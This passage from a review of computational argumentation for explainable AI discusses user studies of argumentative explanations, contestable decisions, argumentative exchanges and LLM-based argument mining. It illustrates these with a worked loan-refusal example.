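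A related dispute concerns reinstatement, in which a reply to an objection makes the original claim acceptable again. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, who interviewed people in person and found that they accepted a claim again after such a reply, but trusted it less than if nobody had attacked it. DF-QuAD has the same feature, because a weakened attack still lowers an argument's strength. Critics of the experiment think it shows at most that it is better for an argument to be unattacked than attacked. They add that participants may interpret the examples differently from the experimenters, and that a theory of how people ought to argue need not match how they do argue.

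Different semantics can give different verdicts on a graph with cycles, and Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, asked which of them best predicts human judgement. A later experiment used twelve graphs, most of them more complex than those in earlier studies, and showed participants the arguments in words and a picture of the attacks. The best predictors were grounded semantics and a semantics called CF2. In Caminada's circle of accusations, grounded semantics leaves Bert, Ernie and Elmo all undecided, while CF2 considers the cases in which each of them is right. If all three also attack a fourth argument, CF2 rejects it, because in each case one of its attackers is accepted, but grounded semantics leaves it undecided too. Some participants reasoned in a simpler way that grounded semantics predicts very well, and others in a more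 demanding way that CF2 mostly predicts. A bank that uses grounded semantics would therefore match the reasoning of only some of its customers when arguments form a circle.

### Which arguments do people choose as an explanation?

Fan and Toni require every argument in an explanation to defend the topic argument, directly or through a chain of defences. *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024) tested whether people follow a similar rule. Participants selected arguments from an argument graph to explain another argument in it. The study compared their selections with two formal notions, related admissibility and directly related admissibility, and found both cognitively plausible.

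For the master's thesis behind this work, *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers (2023) collected explanations from 127 participants. They preferred small sets of *direct defenders*, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the topic. In the original loan graph, the loan's only direct defender is *c*, the bank's fault, which Fan and Toni's method also selects.

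In a longer chain, Fan and Toni's explanation can include more than the direct defenders. Suppose the engineers counter *c* by saying that the payment log shows no fault, and the applicant replies that the log was switched off that day. Fan and Toni's explanation has to include her reply, because nothing else answers the engineers. Somebody who names only direct defenders would give only the bank's fault. That explanation is shorter and fits Miller's conclusion that people select one or two causes out of many, but it omits her reply, on which the decision depends.

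Scheffers warns that the difficulty of the task may have affected the results. A person who struggles to follow a graph might choose the nearest defender because it is easy to find, not because it explains best. The thesis also leaves explanations of rejected arguments to future work, although applicants who are refused a loan are more likely to ask for an explanation than those who are approved. The participants were giving explanations, so their choices don't show how much a recipient needs to understand.

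### Do the explanations improve understanding or trust?

The best evidence that argumentative explanations can teach people how a system works comes from film recommendations. In 2020 the designers of the recommender that predicts ratings from films, actors and genres ran a preliminary trial with 75 crowdworkers. Participants rated films they had seen, and the system then listed films it expected them to like or dislike. When participants disagreed with a prediction, the system explained it in two of three formats: a table, a short text, or a conversation in which the user could ask why. A text might explain that the system expected the user to like *Breakfast at Tiffany's* for its actors. It had inferred from a high rating for *My Fair Lady* that the user liked Audrey Hepburn.

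Fifty-one people received explanations. Before and after the first one, they chose which of nine descriptions best matched how the system worked. Significantly more people chose the only fully correct description afterwards, whichever explanation format they had seen. Their trust in the system also rose, but their own sense of how well they understood it did not change.

This is unusual for explainable AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people, and found that explanations generally helped people feel that they understood a model but had mixed effects on tested understanding. It would be encouraging if argumentative explanations improved real understanding without making people overconfident. But the trial had no group that went without an explanation, and everybody answered the same question twice,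 so some people may have chosen better the second time because they had thought about it more. The trial also didn't include another kind of explanation, so the gain may have come from the facts in the explanations rather than their argumentative structure.

Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations*, followed this with studies that varied the explanations' characteristics. People generally preferred more information, but their tastes differed widely.

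Users have had mixed reactions to conversation, which many researchers regard as the natural form for argument. In the 2020 trial, people tended to prefer the static text to the conversation, and some explained that they wanted all the information up front. Even so, 18 of the 19 conversations included at least two questions or comments from the user. *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, a dissertation, reports that letting users question a recommender, either by clicking through options or in ordinary language, can improve their ratings of the explanations and of the system's transparency and trustworthiness. Higher ratings don't show that users understood more, however. Rong and colleagues also found that interactive models tend to do better with users.

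### Does arguing with a machine improve performance?

Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, measured performance directly. Sixty people each played a treasure-hunt game with two robots. The robot searched an arena for objects, and the pair scored points for finding and correctly identifying them. One robot obeyed commands, while the other carried out an action only after it and the human had agreed on it.

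The human and the robot reached agreement through an argumentation-based dialogue. The robot stored beliefs about things such as its location, its battery and the objects it had found, along with a record of what the human had said. It could assert only what it could support with a fact or an argument built from its rules. When its beliefs conflicted with the human's, the software looked for evidence on each side and accepted the claim, rejected it or left it undecided. Teams performed significantly better when they shared decisions, and participants clearly preferred working that way.

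Explanation was only one part of what this study tested. The second robot also contributed its own knowledge and had a say in the plan, so a robot that proposed good routes without giving reasons might have raised the scores as much. To isolate the effect of the arguments, researchers would need a third robot that shared decisions but never explained its proposals. Azhar and Sklar also mention a 22-person study of the same argumentation software without robots, whose results indicated that it could help people formulate decisions carefully.

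### What do doctors make of these explanations?

Doctors can compare a diagnostic explanation with their own reasoning, which few crowdworkers can do. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) recruited eight physicians from two German hospitals. The physicians had to diagnose whether a patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes.

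A Bayesian network made the predictions, and the researchers turned the output of LIME and of a counterfactual method into sentences that follow three patterns:

- **Attribution:** because two features are present, the patient most likely has this diagnosis.
- **Counterfactual:** if two features had been different, the patient would most likely have had another diagnosis.
- **Exclusion:** because of two features, the doctor can most likely rule out another diagnosis.

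The physicians read ten case reports based on real patients, gave their own diagnoses and reasons, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. They found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They rated all three kinds low or moderate for completeness, and most said they wouldn't use anything similar to explain a case to a colleague.

The low ratings for exclusion are surprising because, when physicians gave their own reasons, they most often described a case as typical of the diagnosis or ruled out the alternatives. In interviews afterwards, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked seeing the same patterns for every patient, whether the case was simple or ambiguous.

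The researchers changed some of the attribution arguments in a way that made them more plausible. If the two features that LIME ranked highest weren't on a list that medical experts had drawn up for the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential features that were. A doctor would naturally find the result more convincing, but it describes the model less accurately, so the change can raise the ratings while hiding a fault in the model.

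The explanations also had little chance to improve a diagnosis, because in eight of the ten cases every physician reached the correct diagnosis before seeing them. The study didn't measure whether anyone's diagnosis changed. The explanations are arguments in the everyday sense, but the researchers didn't build a graph of attacks and supports or apply argumentation semantics. The physicians also didn't see LIME's scores in their usual form, so we can't tell from their ratings whether putting the scores into words helped.

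### Words or charts?

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to separate the form of an explanation from its content. The study tested explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. None of the explanations used an argument graph. Some participants compared a bar chart of SHAP scores with a bar chart of *occlusion* scores, which show how far the predicted risk would change if one feature were reset to a healthy patient's value. Others compared the SHAP chart with the occlusion scores written as sentences, for instance that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by about 31%.

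Participants rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10. The averages were:

| Explanation | General public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores in a chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion scores in a chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion scores in sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Rago, Palfi and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The general public's ratings support this, since the same occlusion scores were rated about a point higher when they were written as sentences, but the students rated the two formats almost equally. Trust also differed between the groups. The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart. The researchers didn't test the SHAP scores in sentences because they couldn't find a simple wording that would represent them fairly.

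The study also tested understanding by asking participants which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages they had just seen. It found no evidence that they did better with occlusion than with SHAP, and only the students who saw occlusion scores did reliably better than chance. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students had correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four explanations, so people could tell which bar was longest without knowing what its length meant.

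An experiment that compares a written argument with a SHAP chart could favour the argument merely because it is in sentences. Experiments also need to compare drawn graphs with written dialogues. Liedeker and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians sometimes preferred text to graphics, and fewer explanations to more. Participants in the 2020 film trial, however, slightly preferred the table to the text.

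### How far does the evidence go?

The four experiments that bear most closely on whether explanations help differ in what they explained and what they compared it with.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the explanation | Comparison | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film trial, 2020 | 51 crowdworkers | argument graph taken from the recommender | the same people before the explanation | recognising how the system works |
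| Azhar and Sklar | 60 people | the robot's own arguments | a robot that obeyed commands | points in the game |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 8 physicians | LIME and counterfactuals in sentences | the other sentence patterns | none |
| Rago, Palfi and colleagues | 94 lay people and 69 medical students | SHAP and occlusion scores | the other scores and formats | recognising what the scores mean |

None of these experiments compared an argument graph with SHAP scores for the same decisions. Two used a graph and two used feature scores, but none used both. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* compares SHAP with arguing agents, but it doesn't fill this gap because its judge seems to have been a trained model rather than a person.

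The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Only one of the four studies recruited practising experts, and it had eight. The crowdworkers in the film trial had little to lose from a bad recommendation and an incentive to finish quickly, as the designers acknowledged. Someone who has just been refused a loan would probably read an explanation more carefully, and might be less willing to accept it.

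The more demanding measure is whether people can predict what the system will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) uses it for heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision. Participants look at plots of data over time and predict whether a simulated AI will put each one in class A or class B. During training they see the AI's answer after every prediction, and their score is the share they get right in a later test. The experimenters randomly assign each person to heatmaps that overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region the AI really used. The same design would suit argument graphs of neural networks, because SpArX and similar methods produce graphs that are only partly faithful, and an error score alone doesn't show how much faithfulness a reader needs.

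Experimenters could use the loan case to compare argument graphs with SHAP. One group of participants would read the SHAP scores and another the argument graph, both written in plain sentences. The experimenters would then ask both groups whether the bank would still have lent if it had not caused the missed payments. The correct answer is no, although the SHAP scores suggest yes. If graphs help, the second group should answer correctly more often. As a check, the experimenters could also ask what would have happened without the stable income. The SHAP score predicts the resulting drop exactly, so the two groups should do about equally well.

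## Can a user question an explanation and change the outcome?

In most of the experiments described so far, people read an explanation but could not change the decision by replying. A refused loan applicant is in the same position when the bank shows her a finished argument graph. Suppose the graph contains her missed repayments (*b*) and her stable income (*d*) but not the bank's fault (*c*), so the loan (*a*) ends at 0.40 and the bank refuses. The software could use a dispute tree to answer her questions one at a time, but every answer would come from a graph that the bank completed before she asked. She would have no way to add her best argument, the bank's fault, to that graph.

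### Exchanging arguments

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, define a conversation in which both sides can add arguments. Each side has a private QBAF about the same topic argument, and its own formula for computing strengths. A final strength above 0.5 counts as a positive stance, one below 0.5 as negative, and exactly 0.5 as neutral. If the two stances differ, an exchange begins:

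1. The sides share a graph that contains only the topic argument.
2. The software adds one or more attacks or supports from its private graph.
3. The user copies anything new into her private graph and decides what base score to give each new argument. The scores of arguments she already had stay the same.
4. If the two stances now agree, the exchange ends. Otherwise it is her turn to add an argument, and the software does the copying and scoring.
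5. The sides take turns until they agree or have nothing more to add. Neither can withdraw an argument.

In the loan case, the bank's software opens with *b*, which the applicant already knows about, and she replies with *c*. If the software gives *c* a base score of 0.9, *a* rises to 0.76 in the software's private graph and the two sides agree. If it gives *c* a base score of 0.2, *a* rises only to 0.48 and the bank still refuses the loan. Because base scores are private, she would learn that her argument had failed but not that the software had given it a low score.

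Rago and colleagues prove that every argument in the shared graph connects to the rest, that the graph has no cycles, and that the final stances don't depend on who added which argument or in what order. If both sides use DF-QuAD and end in agreement, the graph also contains at least one argument that points in the direction a stance moved, so an observer can find a possible reason for the change. None of these results guarantees that the sides will agree, or that the side with the better case will win.

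The strongest argument a user can add isn't always the most effective. In one example, the software gives the topic argument a strength of 0.336. The user could attack the software's main objection with an argument of strength 0.6, or back up a point in favour with an argument of strength 0.5. The attack raises the software's figure to 0.42, which still counts as negative. The supporting argument raises it to 0.546 and ends the dispute.

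The team tested the method in a simulation, with no human participants. They drew pairs of private graphs, each with 15 arguments, from random graphs of 30 arguments, and kept only the pairs that disagreed. They ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting. The simulated users in this table marked down each new argument by 0.2, to imitate people's reluctance to accept evidence against their own view.

| What the software adds | Does the user reply? | Base score the software gives the user's arguments | Exchanges that end in agreement | Share of agreements on the software's original view |
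|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to four arguments at once | no | – | 8.6% | 100% |
| its strongest argument each turn | yes | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| its strongest argument each turn | yes | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| its strongest argument each turn | yes | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| the argument it expects to have most effect | yes | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

Agreement became more common as the software scored the user's arguments higher, mostly because the software changed its stance more often. It did so in about 4% of all exchanges when it scored those arguments at 0, and in about 44% when it scored them at 1. The random graphs have no correct answer, so these rates don't show whether the better-founded view prevailed. The simulation also assumes that both sides tell the truth and agree on which arguments attack which, although Polberg and Hunter's readers often disagreed about the attacks.

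### Contesting the refusal

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a reason behind an output and have the output change if the challenge holds. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that contestability requires an explanation to challenge, grounds for the challenge, a way for the two sides to interact, and redress, meaning a way to correct the system. Their position paper proposes a direction for research but does not test it.

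The loan case contains all four elements. The bank explains that the missed repayments outweighed the applicant's income. The applicant produces a letter in which the branch manager admits that the payment system failed. When the bank adds *c* to the graph with its usual base score of 0.9, the loan's score rises from 0.40 to 0.76 and the refusal becomes an approval.

This differs from the advice in counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income". That advice describes how she could meet the system's criteria next time but, as Leofante and colleagues point out, leaves out the possibility that the decision was wrong.

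They distinguish challenges to an output, to the reasoning behind it, and to the model as a whole. In their loan example, the rules refuse applicants who have not been continuously employed, and any career break counts as an interruption. A mother would learn from a feature score that her career break counted against her. The rule would also let her see that the software treats parental leave as a break in employment, so she could object that this is unfair. Redress could mean adding an exception for parental leave.

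Correcting a wrong entry in someone's file is simpler because the model stays the same. Recording that the bank was at fault is the same kind of correction if the software already has a field for it. If not, the bank has to change how the software reasons, then decide whether to reopen the cases of other people it refused on the same grounds.

Some faults can't be seen in any single case. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a fraud-detection algorithm that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities told families to pay back money. A family that saw only the reasons in its own file could not have discovered the pattern. Someone with access to the whole model, or to many decisions, had to look for it.

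### Working backwards from the answer

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, treat contesting as a search problem. In their graphs, every attack and support has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. The user names the final strength she wants for the topic argument, and an algorithm looks for weights that produce it:

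1. Change each weight by a tiny amount and record how much the topic argument's strength changes.
2. Move all the weights in the direction that brings the strength closer to the target, keeping them between 0 and 1.
3. Recalculate, and repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target or the algorithm has run 1,000 rounds. If it fails, start again from different weights.

For graphs without cycles and the usual formulas, the weights can provably produce any strength between a lowest and a highest value. In tests on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size, the algorithm always reached the target under all three formulas, in less than 1.5 seconds on average. The target was always the midpoint of the possible range, so it was always reachable in principle. The graphs imitated recommender systems, and again no users took part.

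A user can ask for a rating outside the reachable range. In the paper's example, a film is rated 0.827 and the user wants 0.3. Removing the influence of the acting, the film's biggest advantage, lowers the rating only to 0.802. On the figures given, also removing the influence of the themes and giving full weight to the one objection, the writing, would still leave it at about 0.78. The user can't get 0.3 unless the film's base score also changes.

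A greater difficulty for decisions like loans is that the algorithm can change a weight without any evidence that it is wrong. Suppose every weight in the applicant's graph starts at 1, *c* is missing, and she asks for 0.76. The algorithm would reduce the weight of the attack from *b* to *a* to about 0.1. She would get the same result as if she had proved that the bank was at fault, but only because she asked for it. This is reasonable for film recommendations, where the user is the authority on her own taste, but a bank would need a reason to count missed repayments at a tenth of their usual weight. The strength-change explanations of Kampik and colleagues have the same limit, because they identify changes to base scores that would reverse a decision without showing that the original scores are wrong.

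### Who checks that the challenge is true?

Under grounded semantics, a false excuse works as well as a true one until someone at the bank replies to it. In a QBAF, protection against false excuses has to come from the base score. Any score above 0.25 for *c* reverses the refusal, so software that gave every new claim 0.5, as in some of the simulated exchanges, would approve any applicant in her position who blamed the bank. Giving every new claim 0 would stop false excuses from working, but it would also prevent honest applicants from contesting anything by adding a new fact.

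A low score in between doesn't solve the problem. If the bank gives each unverified claim 0.1, a single claim raises the loan's score only to 0.44. But DF-QuAD combines the attackers of an argument, so three such claims against *b* have a combined strength of 0.27, and the loan's score rises to 0.51. An applicant could reach that score by wording one excuse in three ways, unless the bank recognised that they were the same.

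The proposals contain little about how to prevent this. Rago and colleagues leave malicious participants to future work. Leofante and colleagues require a challenger to give grounds but don't set out a procedure for judging them, though they cite work from 2015 on identifying malicious behaviour in debates with several participants. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, acknowledge that users may supply misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident. They suggest limiting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted contributors, and describe these as partial safeguards. Trust is an awkward criterion for the loan applicant, because the bank distrusts her based on the record she is disputing.

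*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more concrete safeguard, in software built for a different purpose. A person and a language model use the software to build arguments from a collection of documents. The model can propose changes to the argument graph, but none takes effect until the person accepts it. The software records where each part of an argument came from, and the person can mark each part as confirmed, questioned or rejected. A bank could adapt this by letting the applicant propose *c*, with the manager's letter attached, and having an employee check it against the payment log. But the employee would work for the party accused of the mistake, so a disputed case might need somebody independent.

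Vink and colleagues tested GroundWork with four experts in consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts distinguished the role of evidence in an argument from its standing, which depended on its authority, credibility, recency and context. A base score combines all of these into one number. If the bank gives the manager's letter 0.2, the applicant can't tell whether it doubts the signature or thinks the letter is out of date, and the two objections need different replies. The study also found a tension between the graph's fixed structure and the flexible way experts work. Four people are too few to show how common these reactions are, and they were building their own arguments rather than contesting a decision about themselves.

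### Evidence without a recommendation

In each of these methods, the software starts with a verdict and the user argues against it. Tim Miller, who wrote the 2019 review of human explanation, proposed an alternative in 2023 called *evaluative AI*. The software shows the evidence for and against several hypotheses and lets the person choose, without recommending one. He argues that people who see a recommendation first may follow or dismiss it without thinking much about the evidence.

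In a 2026 paper, Yin, Miller and colleagues propose argument graphs as the basis for evaluative AI. Each hypothesis and piece of evidence is an argument with a base score, and weighted links show which evidence supports or attacks which hypothesis. A formula computes each argument's strength, which determines how the hypotheses rank. In a simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. A doctor who disagreed could change a weight or add a test result and see the ranking change.

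In an earlier approach by Le and colleagues (2024), software scores how strongly each piece of evidence supports or opposes a hypothesis. A graph can add intermediate steps, so a doctor can see that a cough affects the choice of treatment only through a diagnosis.

Yin and colleagues list seven principles that a ranking should meet, and state that several existing formulas satisfy the first four. One of those four principles is that adding evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank. The formulas guarantee only that the hypothesis's own strength won't fall, so a symptom that slightly supports one diagnosis and strongly supports its rival can still lower the first one's rank. They leave open whether any existing formula meets a fifth principle, that small changes in the evidence shouldn't reorder the ranking.

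A ranked list also brings back part of the problem that evaluative AI is meant to solve, because a hurried doctor may take the top item as a recommendation. The position paper describes the ranking as the system's preferences and not as a decision, but it reports no experiment testing whether doctors would treat it that way.

Vasileiou and colleagues, also in a position paper, want software and people to revise an argument graph together. In their example, the graph supports prescribing a drug because the symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, a reason not to take this drug, and the recalculated graph may then support not prescribing it. They also list questions for testing such a system, including whether inspecting and correcting the graph takes longer than working without it, whether the joint decisions contain fewer errors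 than those of the person or the software alone, and how easily people find and fix mistakes.

### Fitting the explanation to the person

A loan officer, an applicant and a regulator need different explanations of the same refusal. *Clash of the Explainers* uses arguments to choose between explanation methods, and in its house-price example it recommends counterfactuals over LIME. The rules behind that choice reflect the estate agency's preferences, which rank trustworthiness above low computing needs, and low computing needs above short explanations. One rule excludes any method that needs a lot of computation.

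The printed rules don't support the recommendation. LIME loses to an argument against methods that need a lot of computation, but the list of facts says that LIME needs little and counterfactuals need a lot, so the rules as written favour LIME. An advantage of writing the choice out as arguments is that a reader can find this mistake and contest it. The method's developers haven't tested it with people, and they assume that an accurate description of the recipient already exists.

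*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on interfaces for explainable AI in general and counted 95 interactive ones and 47 static ones. Interaction usually meant things like filtering, asking for more detail, or trying a different input. These features help users explore a decision but don't necessarily let them correct it.

The design advice in the review exposes three gaps in the argumentation methods described here:

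- **Wording.** Cappuccio and colleagues recommend clear language without jargon. "*b* attacks *a* with strength 0.8" fails this test, and "your two missed repayments counted heavily against you" passes it. But the plain version loses the number, which she needs if she wants to check how close the decision was.
- **Adaptation.** They also recommend fitting the content to the reader's background and expertise. The participants in argumentative exchanges choose arguments by their expected effect on the verdict, and nothing in the method checks whether the other side can understand them.
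- **Quantity.** The review favours revealing information gradually. Argumentative exchanges can do this by adding one argument per turn, but long exchanges are tiring, and a limit has a cost. When Rago and colleagues let the software add at most four arguments, the share of simulated exchanges that ended in agreement fell from 18.8% to 11.9%. How many arguments a real applicant would put up with is a separate question, which a simulation can't answer.

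### What rights does the applicant have?

The EU rule closest to contestability is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them under certain conditions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires them. Even then, as Prajescu and Confalonieri explain, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can challenge the decision.

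Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives an explicit right to an explanation, which covers the loan case because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The start date is less clear. In 2025, Prajescu and Confalonieri gave it as 2 August 2027. The Act as published in 2024 generally applies from 2 August 2026, with later dates for some provisions, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An applicant who wants to rely on Article 86 would need to check the Act's current text.

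Neither law requires an argument graph, and a bank could explain a refusal in an ordinary letter. The GDPR's right to human intervention is relevant to the problem of false challenges because it lets a person examine the applicant's evidence. If the bank also kept a graph, that person could record whether they accepted *c*, what base score they gave it and which document they relied on. The applicant could then contest that judgement too.

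## What makes argument graphs hard to build and compute?

A bank employee who accepts the applicant's evidence needs a graph to add it to. The loan graph has only four arguments and three arrows, so a person can calculate the result by hand. In practice, somebody has to find the arguments, choose a rule for evaluating them, and apply that rule to graphs that may be much larger.

### Finding the arguments

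For most of the field's history, designers wrote the arguments and rules themselves. Vasileiou and colleagues say that this reliance on hand-crafted knowledge often limited practical use. A bank would have to write down every exception to its lending rules before an applicant needed one. Past cases can supply arguments automatically, as in the case-based method, but only after somebody has listed the factors in each case. Many of the reasons people give are in ordinary text, and *argument mining* means extracting them with software. It usually involves four steps:

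1. Split the text into units and discard those that aren't part of an argument.
2. Sort the remaining units into types, such as claims and premises.
3. Decide which units bear on which.
4. Label each of these relations as support or attack.

Suppose the applicant writes, "I missed two payments because your system rejected them, and I've had the same job for nine years." The software should find the missed repayments (*b*), the bank's fault (*c*) and the stable income (*d*), and supply the conclusion she never states, that the bank should lend (*a*). The word "because" makes the rejected payments look like support for what comes before. They explain why she missed the payments, but in the loan graph they attack the objection that the missed payments raise.

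Vassiliades and colleagues (2021) reported that earlier reviews of argument mining had found that software struggled with long exchanges and that there was too little annotated text to train it on. A 2016 survey by Longo proposed dividing the work of building and judging a graph among five trained classifiers, but found that there wasn't enough data to train them all. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotated text is still scarce and that existing datasets use different definitions of the parts of an argument. This makes it risky to train a model on one kind of text and use it on another. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) concludes that leading models learn patterns specific to their datasets rather than general features of arguments, so a bank couldn't assume that a model trained on student essays would work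 on its customers' letters.

### How accurate is argument mining now?

Large language models can attempt all four steps without special training, but they do best when someone else has already done the first three. *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (Faugier, Armetta and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 90.59% for a small language model trained to identify relations between arguments. (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.) *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if a text was for or against a thesis. GPT-5.2 was wrong on about 8% of arguments from debate websites and on 22% of a second dataset, where the text might also contain no argument. The models tested often missed implicit criticism, and their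 answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

Accuracy falls sharply when the software also has to work out what each unit is attached to. Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss4Arg*, tested this on the official brochures that Swiss voters receive before a referendum. GPT-5.4, without further training or examples, correctly labelled 60% of the units as claims, premises or neither. SwissBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on the brochures, got 87% right. Among the units that each model had labelled correctly, GPT-5.4 identified both the right target and the right relation 43% of the time, and SwissBERT 49%.

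Some of these errors reflect real ambiguity. Twelve native speakers who annotated the same brochures were unanimous on only 67% of the relation labels. The software is therefore scored against a majority vote, and a reasonable reader may draw some of the arrows counted as wrong.

Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, also found that the main difficulty was identifying relations. Models had to build whole graphs from television debates, Reddit threads and a mystery game. Related statements were often far apart, and on Reddit about a quarter of the relations linked units at least three sentences from each other. Attacks were also rare, at about 1.5 per conversation compared with 6 supports. Rare attacks make training harder, which may be why language models with no training for the task beat trained RoBERTa models on student essays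 in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026). Attacks matter most for explanation, because without them nothing in the graph can answer an objection.

Pirozelli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models do the whole process step by step. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. It got about 81% of the relations right, counting only arguments where it had found at least two of the textbook's units. A separate step handles undercuts, such as the applicant's reply that the bank caused the missed payments. Two annotators rated its handling of these at 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained undercuts.

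The system did much worse on two standard datasets. These are its F1 scores, in per cent, for finding relations and labelling them correctly:

| Method | Abstracts of clinical trials | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, doing every step | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Language models, given the correct units | 46.2 | 22.7 |
| Trained system from 2022, doing every step | 38.7 | 55.2 |

The near-zero score is partly an artefact of the test, which counts a unit only if it begins and ends exactly where the annotators' unit does. The language models weren't trained to divide text that way. But even with the correct units, the system found few of the right relations in the essays, which are much longer than the textbook arguments. Splitting text is difficult for other models too. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.21 on a task of this kind, and the best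 model trained for it scored 0.27.

Small error rates add up in a graph. If software has an 80% chance of finding each of the three arrows in the loan graph, independently of the others, it finds all three only about half the time. At 49% per arrow, it finds all three about 12% of the time. Under DF-QuAD, losing just one arrow, either the attack from *c* to *b* or the support from *d* to *a*, turns the approval into a refusal. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that their graphs varied considerably from run to run, so an applicant who asked for her explanation twice might receive two different ones.

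### Which rule should judge the arguments?

Even a perfect graph doesn't determine a verdict until someone chooses a semantics. When the applicant's claim that the bank was at fault (*c*) and the engineers' claim that the payment log shows no fault (*e*) attack each other, grounded semantics accepts neither, while preferred semantics gives one extension for each. The designer must then decide whether an argument has to be in every extension (*sceptical* acceptance) or in at least one (*credulous* acceptance). The sceptical rule accepts neither claim, and the credulous rule accepts both, although they contradict each other.

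The sceptical rule and grounded semantics can also disagree. Suppose one witness says the payments failed on the bank's server (*m*), and another says they never reached the server because the bank's app crashed (*n*). The two accounts attack each other, but both make the missed payments the bank's fault, so both attack *b*. The preferred extensions are {*a*, *m*} and {*a*, *n*}. Both include the loan (*a*), so the sceptical rule grants it. Grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided, because neither *m* nor *n* can defeat *b* until the conflict between them is settled. Most people would probably side with the applicant, but a cautious bank might want to know what happened before it lends.

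Stable semantics poses a different problem when Bert, Ernie and Elmo accuse each other in a circle, because there is no stable extension. Each of their arguments then trivially belongs to every stable extension, so software that applied the sceptical rule literally would accept all three.

In QBAFs, the verdict can depend on the formula, as the loan graph has shown under DF-QuAD, the quadratic energy formula and Potyka's neural-network formula with weights of 1 and −1. Because *a* starts at 0.5 and needs more than 0.5, all three formulas grant the loan only if the income argument *d* is stronger than what remains of the missed repayments. They disagree about how much remains. This table shows the final strength of the missed repayments, which start at 0.8, for two base scores of the bank's fault:

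| Formula | Bank's fault at 0.9 | Bank's fault at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Neural-network formula | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With the bank's fault at 0.9, an applicant whose income argument scores 0.5 gets the loan under the first two formulas but not under the third. The last column shows that the formulas differ on whether a conclusive reply should cancel an objection. It does under DF-QuAD, but under the neural-network formula a customer with undeniable proof that the bank was at fault would still have three-quarters of the objection counted against her, which a lender would find hard to defend.

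Researchers have mostly approached the choice of formula by listing properties that a good one should have. Čyras and colleagues cite two papers on this by Pietro Baroni, Rago and Toni, the first on how many properties are needed. Properties can rule out bad formulas, but they still leave several to choose from. The neural-network formula satisfies nearly all of the fourteen properties that Potyka checked, and none of the fourteen prevents the result in the table. The designer still has to test a formula on cases where the right answer is clear.

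The choice between Dung's semantics matters less often. *An Experimental Analysis on the Similarity of Argumentation Semantics*, by Cerutti, Thimm and Vallati, points out that they all accept the same arguments if a graph has no cycles. Graphs built from past cases have no cycles, because each attack on a past case comes from a case with more factors or from the new case, which nothing attacks. The paper also compared the semantics on about a million tiny graphs and several thousand larger ones, most of which had cycles or could have them. In graphs generated from ASPIC-style rules, the grounded extension was on average the same as the set of arguments that the sceptical rule accepts, and in graphs derived from assumption-based argumentation it was close. It was a poor approximation of that set when attacks were scattered at random or the graph had many stable extensions.

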